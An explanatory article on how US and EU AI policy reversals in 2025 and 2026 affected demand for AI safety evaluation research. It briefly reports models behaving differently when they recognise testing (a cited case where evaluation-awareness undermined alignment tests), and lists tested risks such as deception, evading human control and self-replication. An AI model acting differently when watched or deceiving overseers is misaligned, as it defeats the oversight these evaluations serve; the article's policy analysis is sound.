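# Political reversals in AI policy and safety research left without demand

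## What it means for safety research to depend on regulation

A political reversal in AI policy is a government decision that removes, redirects, blocks or postpones a policy others had planned on. In 2023 and 2024, many researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities prepared work for users they expected new laws and agencies to provide. From late 2024 onwards, governments in the United States and the European Union took some of those users away. Research is left without demand when its intended user no longer pays for it, provides the access it needs, or acts on its results.

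### Evaluations and who carries them out

Most of the research at issue consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation might measure whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, how often it deceives users when deception would help it finish a task, or how much effort it takes to get it to comply with a request it first refused.

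Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. SWE-Bench, for example, contains 2,294 software problems drawn from real projects. *The Evals Gap* (2024), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports that many of these problems turned out to be underspecified or unsolvable, and that skilled engineers had to check samples by hand to produce a corrected version. A good suite of tests can take a small team months to build, and running it is often only about a tenth of the total effort and cost.

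The main alternative is red-teaming, in which evaluators search for ways to make a model fail or misbehave and adapt their attacks to that model. The results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a clean result does not establish that the risk is low, because testers with little access or few resources often miss flaws. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Apollo Research's work on Anthropic's Claude 4.6, where the model remarked so often on being under evaluation that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Much evaluation work is therefore still research into how to test.

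Developers run the largest share of tests, on their own models. Some governments have testing institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The remaining testers are third-party evaluators, which are neither the developer nor a government. They include METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their systems, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and companies such as Gray Swan, which tests how well safeguards resist attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the dedicated safety evaluation workforce is probably a few hundred full-time people. It puts METR's staff at 21 to 50, compared with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at UK AISI. The paper also distinguishes evaluations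 from audits, which examine an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure outsiders that the claims are true or that the organisation meets a standard. An evaluation may be one piece of evidence in an audit.

Developers most often use a finished evaluation to decide whether to release a model. The leading developers have published safety frameworks that tie precautions to test results. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its framework allowed the release of models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and the company released it. Developers also publish results in the system card, a document that describes a new model's behaviour and risks. Government testers report problems to developers. Brundage and colleagues note that the British and American institutes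 found safety issues that developers fixed before release. A law can also attach a legal consequence to a result.

### What a rule can supply

Regulatory demand is a need for research that arises because a law, order or public agency requires the research, pays for it, or is expected to do either. A rule can give an evaluator someone to pay for the work, access to the model, and a user who must act on the result. An evaluator can lose one of these and keep the others.

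Without a rule requiring outside evaluation, money for it comes mostly from philanthropy and from the developers themselves. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. It also receives government money, from UK AISI and from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. The contract provides a small part of METR's income and is a direct example of demand created by regulation. Apollo Research saw little such demand in 2024, and wrote that the incentive to pay for tests or build them was small because most evaluation rested on voluntary commitments.

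Even a well-funded evaluator can do little without access to the model. Serious testing may require access before release, a version of the model without its usual refusals, or the model's written reasoning. As of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only the access any customer has, and the few with more worked under confidential contracts, rarely for more than a few weeks. A developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. A reader's comment under METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several AI companies, points to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that a company could have left the exercise silently at any time. A legal right to test would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers' consent more than extra funding would.

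The user who must act is the hardest of the three to replace. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) conceded that auditors could make only non-binding recommendations, and that audits had little point unless those recommendations led to safer conduct. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the period of OpenAI's o1 models, adds that each alarming result that changes nothing about a release makes the next one easier to ignore. The fixes that developers made after government testing show that a user can act without being forced to. But those fixes were fairly easy to make, and it would be harder to rely on goodwill if a result called for months of delay.

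A safety research programme can keep its funding but lose the user of its results. Suppose a government laboratory has a three-year budget to test models for an agency that can delay their release, and the legislature repeals that power in the second year. The laboratory would still be funded to run the tests, but nobody would have to read its reports. Something similar seems to have happened at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a red-teaming study that was completed but never published, even though the Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for that kind of testing. The change of government may not fully explain this, since a former NIST employee said that similar studies had also been very difficult to release under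 President Biden.

### Enacted and anticipated demand

Regulatory demand for safety research is enacted when a rule in force creates it, and anticipated when researchers plan for it before any rule is in force. Much of the evaluation field grew on anticipated demand. Apollo Research's 2023 plan listed the assumptions its usefulness depended on, and the first two were that regulations would require independent outside audits and would require action after a worrying result. If the assumptions failed, the plan said, auditing might be a poor use of talent, or the strategy would have to change a great deal. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) also described evaluations as "becoming an important pillar of regulations". *AI Safety Evaluations*, a primer for policymakers, reported that most existing AI regulation had yet to use the new methods but that many experts thought they would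 be critical in the long run.

Researchers have a practical reason to start building tests before a law requires them. A suite of tests can take months to build, so there may be no adequate test when a legislature's deadline arrives. Even after a law is enacted, researchers may still have to anticipate some of what it will require. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", but in November 2024 nobody had yet specified those capabilities, and Apollo Research observed that evaluators had to guess which tests the law would need.

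Some people in AI safety regard this kind of planning as a mistake. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a forum post by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations make sense only alongside regulations that do not exist, and that evaluation work draws effort away from passing those regulations. Commenters replied that such laws do exist, in the EU, California and New York among other places, and that legislators find it easier to pass a requirement when competent testers are already at work. The post is right that evaluations depend on regulation, as Apollo had openly stated. It overstates the absence of regulation, although a law that mentions evaluation may still fall well short of one that stops a release. Work in anticipation of regulation has continued. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol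 in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and gives piloting third-party arrangements as one purpose of such work.

Regulation can also produce a lot of testing but very little research. Once a rule fixes a method, companies need someone to apply it to each new product and record the result, and this routine compliance testing can be a healthy business. Brundage and colleagues note that standard information security audits are mature and leading developers already buy them, while methods for checking the protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) lag far behind. If a rule creates paid work only for running tests, most of the cost of inventing them would remain uncovered, which is why Apollo Research asked funders to support development directly. Routine testing can also put safety at risk. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*,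 the policy researcher Miranda Bogen warns of checkbox exercises that give false confidence and replace rigorous investigation.

### A test for dependence

A piece of work depends on a rule to the extent that people would stop paying for the work, permitting it, or acting on it if the rule disappeared. Two hypothetical projects show how much this dependence can vary.

A safety research project can depend on a single clause of a government order. For example, a team might spend a year designing the form that developers would use to report test results to an agency under that clause. The team settles the fields, definitions and filing schedule. If the clause is removed, the agency has no reason to pay for the form, developers have no duty to disclose the information it covers, and no official needs to read it. A few of the definitions might still be useful elsewhere.

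Safety research documents seldom depend entirely on one clause of a regulation. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* for a consultation on NIST's tasks under three sections of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The consultation depended entirely on the order, but the response's advice that outside testers need sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources would apply under almost any policy.

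In the other invented project, a team builds simulated computer networks and measures whether a model can break into them. This project would continue without the rule. A developer would still want the results, because its own safety framework sets precautions according to such abilities. A security agency would want them too, to know what attackers may soon be able to do, and either might pay for the work. But the team's access to the model would be less secure, since the developer could choose which outsiders see it and when. The developer would also decide what to do with the results. A result that would have obliged it to hold back a release would now be only advice.

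### Why researchers expected regulation to grow

Researchers who planned for new rules in 2023 and 2024 had visible reasons to do so. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute at the British government's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023, and the next day NIST (2023) invited organisations to join a consortium that would help the institute develop ways to measure AI safety. Executive Order 14110 had just directed NIST to produce guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities. More than 600 organisations showed interest, according to Crouse (2024) in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, and the consortium opened in February 2024 with over 200 members, which NIST described as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams to date. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that OpenAI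 and Anthropic would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and the institute planned to give both companies feedback on safety, in collaboration with its British counterpart. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a contested bill in California.

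These steps did less for safety research than their number suggests. The consortium asked its members to contribute expertise, models, infrastructure or facilities, so it gave evaluators a chance to be heard more than a source of income. The August agreements did provide access, but they were voluntary, meaning that the developers had no legal duty to let the institute test their models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. Neither company had to delay a model because of what the institute found. The case for expecting safety research to gain a user with real authority rested on where policy appeared to be heading.

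### Four kinds of reversal

Policy then changed direction in four ways. Revocation cancels a measure already in force and ends the duties that rested on it, as happened with Executive Order 14110. Redirection keeps an institution but changes its purpose, as happened with the US AI Safety Institute, so staff and budget may outlast the original work. A veto stops a bill from becoming law, as with California's SB 1047, and so removes demand that researchers had only anticipated. Postponement keeps a duty in law but delays the date it applies, as with parts of the EU AI Act, so those who prepared for it must find a way to wait until it takes effect.

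## What the revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. By then the order had produced finished guidance, unfinished drafts, one round of reports from AI companies and several standing duties. The revocation affected each differently. It did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, which many people thought was part of the order.

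### What the order required

Most of the order's demand for evaluation came from two parts of section 4 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). One part directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were useful in many contexts and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

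A company developing such a model had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected the training process and the weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests based on guidance that NIST would write. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

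The order required Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and it set temporary conditions in the meantime. A model fell under the reporting duty if its training took more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report large computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

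The reporting duty in Section 4.2 rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies to judge whether industry can support national defence. The section only required companies to report. It did not require them to hire outside testers or give them access to a model, so independent evaluators gained neither income nor access from it. It also gave Commerce no power to delay a release. The government gained test results and a reason to care how companies had produced them.

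The other part of section 4 gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming it. NIST's work on evaluation benchmarks had to focus on harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had a similar deadline to plan its own tools, which had to test at least whether models could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. The department also had to consult third-party evaluators where appropriate.

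For people who design evaluations, the link between NIST's guidance and the reporting requirement probably mattered more than either alone. The guidance was voluntary, but companies would have had to report the results of tests based on it. A method included in the guidance could therefore have become the industry's usual form of evidence.

### The reporting rule of September 2024

To carry out the reporting duty, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. BIS then proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. The Federal Register (2024) published the proposal on 11 September, and the public had a month to comment.

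Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, including some about the results of red-team tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days to correct them. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

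BIS kept the order's threshold for models, left biological models to a separate survey, and tripled the network speed at which a cluster would count. It also defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of data, so that developers could not undercount by leaving fine-tuning out.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the proposal's thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and wrote that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It put the total burden for all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, roughly two and a half full-time jobs. That figure covers the paperwork and not the testing behind it, but it suggests that the rule itself would have created little new work.

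The results would also have stayed inside government. BIS promised to treat submissions as confidential under the Defense Production Act, and it justified collecting them by saying that the defence industry needed to know whether it could rely on these models. Outside researchers could not have used the reports to check a developer's claims or compare companies' tests.

### The two orders of January 2025

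Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which President Trump signed on 20 January 2025, revoked Executive Order 14110, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of the relevant part of the US Code. The next day, Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described the revocation as the fulfilment of a campaign promise and expected the new administration to focus less on safeguards and more on AI development. President Trump left in place a separate Biden order of January 2025 on energy and data centres for AI.

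After an executive order is revoked, any document, contract or memo that an agency produced under it on its own legal authority stands until somebody withdraws it. Section 5 of the order of 23 January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, addressed this by directing three White House advisers to review immediately all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the old order (Federal Register, 2025). They had to identify any that were or might be inconsistent with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could until they had finished.

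The order thus called for a review of the earlier work rather than its wholesale cancellation. It named only two documents for revision, both memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had 60 days to revise them. It did not mention evaluation, red-teaming or NIST. But its test was broad enough to justify either ending or keeping almost any safety measure, since the new policy listed national security among its purposes.

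A general freeze on regulation accompanied the change of president. *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that the freeze stopped agencies from proposing new rules or completing earlier ones until the new administration had reviewed them. Work could stop without a formal decision to end it because, according to ARI, career officials normally respond to a revoked order by starting nothing new, and resume ordinary work only once the new leadership has approved it.

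### Finished work, drafts and continuing duties

Finished work was the safest. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), NIST released final versions of three guidance documents on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline. One was the Generative AI Profile, a companion to NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. On the same day NIST released Dioptra, free open-source software for testing how AI systems withstand attack. ARI expected completed projects such as the profile to survive unless the new administration had specific objections. Anyone with a copy of the documents or software could keep using it, even if NIST stopped maintaining it.

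The most important unfinished document for evaluators was NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which closely matched the order's call for guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of such models. The AI Safety Institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) reports that comments from more than 70 experts shaped the second draft. The institute added appendices on existing ways to measure misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cybersecurity. It also clarified the concept of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it.

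The consultation continued after the order behind it was revoked. NIST updated its page on 4 February 2025 and still invited comments until 15 March. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, responded on 14 March, almost two months after the revocation, with material from four of its reports. Two of those came from a study with a 20-person working group, and one of the two had not yet been published.

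NIST does not seem to have issued a final version of its guide to the misuse risks of dual-use AI models. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) called the guide an active initiative as of August 2025, but still a draft. Evaluators can still apply the draft, which was always going to be voluntary, but they lost the order's requirement that companies report test results based on NIST's guidance. Finalizing the guide would not restore that requirement.

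The proposed reporting rule was also still not final in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy. ARI confirms that the Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule, and the freeze then halted the proposal. No final rule appears to have followed, though it is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal. The freeze also halted a companion proposal that would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers.

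The rule might have failed even if the order had survived a little longer. According to ARI, some Republicans in Congress objected to using the Defense Production Act to collect this information, and ARI judged the rule unlikely to survive in its existing form. The revocation removed the instruction to use the Act on AI developers, but it did not repeal the authority BIS relied on, which came from the Act itself and a 2012 delegation in Executive Order 13603. The executive order of June 2026 sought early access to top models through a voluntary framework.

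Recurring duties were the most vulnerable, because each new round of work needed an order in force. Commerce had conducted one survey under the reporting duty, and after 20 January the order no longer required another. Nor did it require agencies to assess AI risks to critical infrastructure each year. Programmes with funding and a timetable were better protected. The order had set up a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers, including those working on safety, computing power, data and models. ARI expected the pilot's existing projects to continue until its planned end in January 2026, but thought the pilot might not take on new ones.

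OMB's memos governed federal agencies' own use of AI. The main one, M-24-10, required extra precautions for uses that could affect people's rights or safety. OMB replaced it with M-25-21. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) explains that neither memo applied to federal grants. M-24-10 expressly exempted grants from its mandatory risk practices, although advocacy groups had asked OMB to include them. The order therefore created almost no demand for evaluation in this large area of public spending, so there was little for a later president to remove.

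Bateyko and Levy examined 40,514 notices of federal funding opportunities from 2009 to 2024, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies. They found 407 that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it, and only nine grant programmes with review criteria or conditions specific to AI. OMB had suggested that agencies could voluntarily apply its risk practices to grants, but there was little sign that they did. The National Institute of Justice was an exception. Its January 2025 notice, issued after the study's period, used language similar to the OMB memo's to require applicants to identify risks to safety and rights.

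### Why the AI Safety Institute did not fall with the order

Commerce had established the AI Safety Institute inside NIST under powers it already had, according to ARI, so revoking the order removed some of the institute's assignments but did not abolish it. Staff could continue unless the new administration directed Commerce to change course. The institute was easy to mistake for a product of the order because the government announced it two days after President Biden signed, and it carried out several of NIST's tasks, including the work on AI 800-1. Frazier wrote that it had been "created in the wake of" the order.

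The institute's voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were also separate from the reporting duty, and the revocation did not cancel them. On 21 January 2025, an evaluator at the institute could therefore still be employed and have a model to test, and this access was more valuable than any the order had provided.

The institute had lost its main political justification. ARI expected it to face close scrutiny and at least a change of name, and the Commerce Department did rename it later in 2025. But more than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had backed a campaign for Congress to authorise the institute by law, and members of both parties had sponsored bills to do so. Without such a law, its survival depended on the Commerce Department.

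### How much the reporting duty would have covered

The revocation did more to reduce the government's use of evaluations than to reduce funding or access. Developers had tested their models before the order and could continue to do so, but they no longer had to report the results to the government. How much this mattered depends partly on how many models the reporting requirement would have covered.

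In 2024 people generally expected coverage to grow. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had argued for using training compute, the total number of operations used in training, as a first filter. A model above the threshold would be subject to notification duties and closer evaluation, and the evaluation would determine what precautions it needed. As companies spent more on training, more models would cross any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to raise such thresholds or cope with a large number of models. BIS also assumed that coverage would grow, and noted that future updates might limit how many more companies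 its rule would affect.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms, which lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less computation, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A literal threshold of 10^26 would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's releases in 2026.

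Counting the later stages of training, as the proposed rule did, would not put these models above the threshold, because Anthropic staff clarified that the figure already includes those stages, according to a forum post (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter there noted that Kaplan's statement covers most models, not all, and guessed that the largest, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. If that is right, the reporting duty would still have applied to the models a government would most want information about. But the commenter based the guess on estimates of cost and hardware, not on figures from the company.

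The threshold was also a poor guide to which smaller models deserved attention. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, the initial stage of training used 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and using more compute at that stage reliably produced stronger models. Developers have since made large gains with other methods, such as training a model on another model's outputs or rewarding it for good reasoning. In an example Radar Digital takes from Kaplan's data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 model at predicting text after initial training, but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability, at 137 against 149.

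Covered companies might still have had to report on models below the threshold. Under the proposed rule, one training run above 10^26 operations or one large cluster was enough to make a company answer BIS's questions. Those questions had to cover red-team results for any dual-use foundation model the company had developed, and the definition of such a model contained no minimum number of operations. But BIS also wrote that it intended the requirements for models that met its technical conditions, so a company would have had grounds to refuse to report on smaller ones.

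If the order had survived, Commerce could have settled that question and changed the threshold without going to Congress. *Training Compute Thresholds* had recommended updating compute thresholds and combining them with other measures, and Kaplan's post now proposes that independent evaluators help judge models by their final capabilities, their ability to escape monitoring and their role in developing new AI. Commerce might not have followed these proposals, since it had expected its updates to limit the number of companies affected. But lowering the threshold or adding a capability test would have meant more work for evaluators. The revocation removed the requirement that Commerce keep the threshold under review.

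## How the US AI Safety Institute was renamed and redirected

The US AI Safety Institute outlived Executive Order 14110, but the Trump administration then redirected it in stages. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It kept testing models for dangerous abilities throughout, but the administration dropped some of its subjects, added others and, in June 2026, stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. When a government redirects an agency instead of abolishing it, an evaluator may keep the same contacts, agreement and even funding, yet find that the agency now asks different questions or no longer shares the answers.

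### Feared layoffs in February 2025

The first threat was to the institute's staff. On President Trump's first day in office, the government's personnel office suggested in a memo that agencies consider firing their probationary employees, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Most of these employees are recent hires, whom agencies can dismiss much more easily than other civil servants. The institute was little more than a year old, so most of its staff were still on probation.

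On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the cuts might be fatal to the institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced two weeks earlier that she was leaving. Axios (2025) noted that the institute's employees had not been invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

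The prediction was wrong. By 4 March the institute had escaped the cuts, and Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credited resistance in Congress, support from technology companies and the staff's technical expertise. The institute also kept its access to models. Anthropic announced that both the American and British institutes had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release. Axios also reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement with the institute under President Biden. Neither side had announced the agreement, and it was unclear whether xAI had offered its Grok model for testing. Musk was then leading the cost-cutting campaign that threatened the institute, and some former officials saw the agreement as a good sign for the institute's future.

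The Senate confirmed Howard Lutnick as Commerce Secretary on the day of the layoff reports. At his confirmation hearing, Meyer recounts, Lutnick had praised NIST's AI expertise and favoured a "light-touch" model in which the United States sets standards that other countries follow. This position left room for some kind of institute.

### The consortium agreement of March 2025

The administration's new priorities first appeared in the terms NIST issued in March 2025 for its research agreement with outside organisations in the institute's consortium. According to a WIRED report carried by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of members. It also left out the development of tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. NIST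 asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", and asked one working group for testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, traced the language about bias to President Trump's January 2025 executive order and objected to treating a scientific subject as a political one. A researcher at one member organisation, who spoke to WIRED anonymously for fear of reprisal, worried that algorithms could discriminate by income without anyone checking them.

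The new terms are good evidence of what the administration wanted, but weaker evidence of what researchers did. WIRED reported that it was unclear whether the wording would change most members' work. Membership had never brought researchers much income. Stella Biderman, head of Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, told WIRED that the changes came more or less directly from the White House. Biderman was not surprised that rewriting the plan had been "necessary to continue to exist", which suggests that the institute dropped some subjects so that it could keep working on others.

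### The mandate of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, but his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also made national security the main reason for testing models. It gave the centre six tasks and kept it inside NIST.

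An agreement between the Commerce Department and the Department of Energy (2024) describes the institute's earlier purpose, which was to test advanced models directly, study new evaluation methods and other areas of AI safety, and publish guidance on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The risks it covered included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that might become deceptive, according to the WIRED report in EMEA Tribune. The table compares these purposes with CAISI's six tasks.

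| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Tests of advanced models | Kept, under the heading of "demonstrable risks" |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Kept, with voluntary agreements for both developers and evaluators |
| Guidance | Safe, secure and trustworthy development and use | Narrower: guidelines on security, and help with voluntary industry standards |
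| Deceptive models | Part of the remit | No mention for American models; a search for covert behaviour in adversaries' systems |
| Fairness and synthetic content | In the consortium's terms until March 2025 | No mention |
| Foreign models | No mention in the 2024 summary of its purpose | Added: their abilities, adoption, security flaws and possible backdoors |
| Foreign regulation | No mention in the 2024 summary of its purpose | Added: opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary" rules on American technology |

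The new mandate preserved the existing work of most people who test models for dangerous capabilities, and it listed evaluators as possible partners. The word "demonstrable" in the mandate mattered more to researchers who study risks that have yet to appear. A team that can show a model writing a working cyberattack fits the mandate easily, but it is harder to make that case for research on whether some later model might resist human control.

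President Trump's AI Action Plan partly closed this gap seven weeks later, in July 2025. It recommended that CAISI and two federal research funders prioritize interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control (keeping them under human control) and robustness against attack, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). It also recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of risks from radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, which Lutnick's examples had left out, and help build a national "ecosystem" for AI evaluation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that the plan recommends this work but does not require agencies to do it. Research on control had therefore regained an official user on paper, but the plan provided no money for it.

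CAISI's tasks involving foreign AI increased the government's demand for evaluators who could look for backdoors or compare Chinese and American models. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

CAISI was also given the task of opposing foreign regulation, and if American officials persuade another government to drop a testing requirement, evaluators lose the demand it would have created. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that this task put the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in doubt, because CAISI seemed more interested in controlling international standards than in collaborating on them. The article acknowledged that the original institute had also served American dominance.

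### Directors, agreements and a renamed consortium in 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI and removed Burns four days into the job. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, links the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised where Burns had worked. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, treated the episode as a change of plan and corrected an earlier version that had said Burns would leave CAISI altogether.

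Chris Fall took over within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning too, after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of the centre as well. Rapid turnover can weaken demand for research even when the budget is stable, because a year-long project needs someone at the agency who will still want the result when it arrives.

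CAISI's access to models grew over the same months. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for testing models before release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the three new agreements without giving a reason. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that the centre was still testing frontier models.

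On 29 May, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment accepting the changes. The consortium would now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI technology. In an FAQ about the change, NIST said that much of the earlier work would continue and that it hoped to "refine and expand" it.

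The consortium's six new task groups include several that evaluators would recognise:

- One group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- Another writes early drafts of standards for testing whether an AI system meets its requirements.
- A group on chemical and biological security, which existed in the old consortium, is starting again.
- A group run with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.

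Work on misinformation returned to the programme about a year after the old consortium's terms had dropped related work on synthetic content. The new work is meant to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, rather than to protect the public against fakes. In the meantime, the AI Action Plan had encouraged NIST to remove references to misinformation from its general framework for managing AI risks.

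It is hard to tell how much research the renaming displaced. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST never published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, so the public could see little of its work even before the name change.

### The halt to publication in June 2026

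On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among those who gave the instruction. The pause was to last while the administration carried out a 2 June executive order that gave other agencies a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Officials expected CAISI to continue its own evaluations and share the results inside government. Some thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

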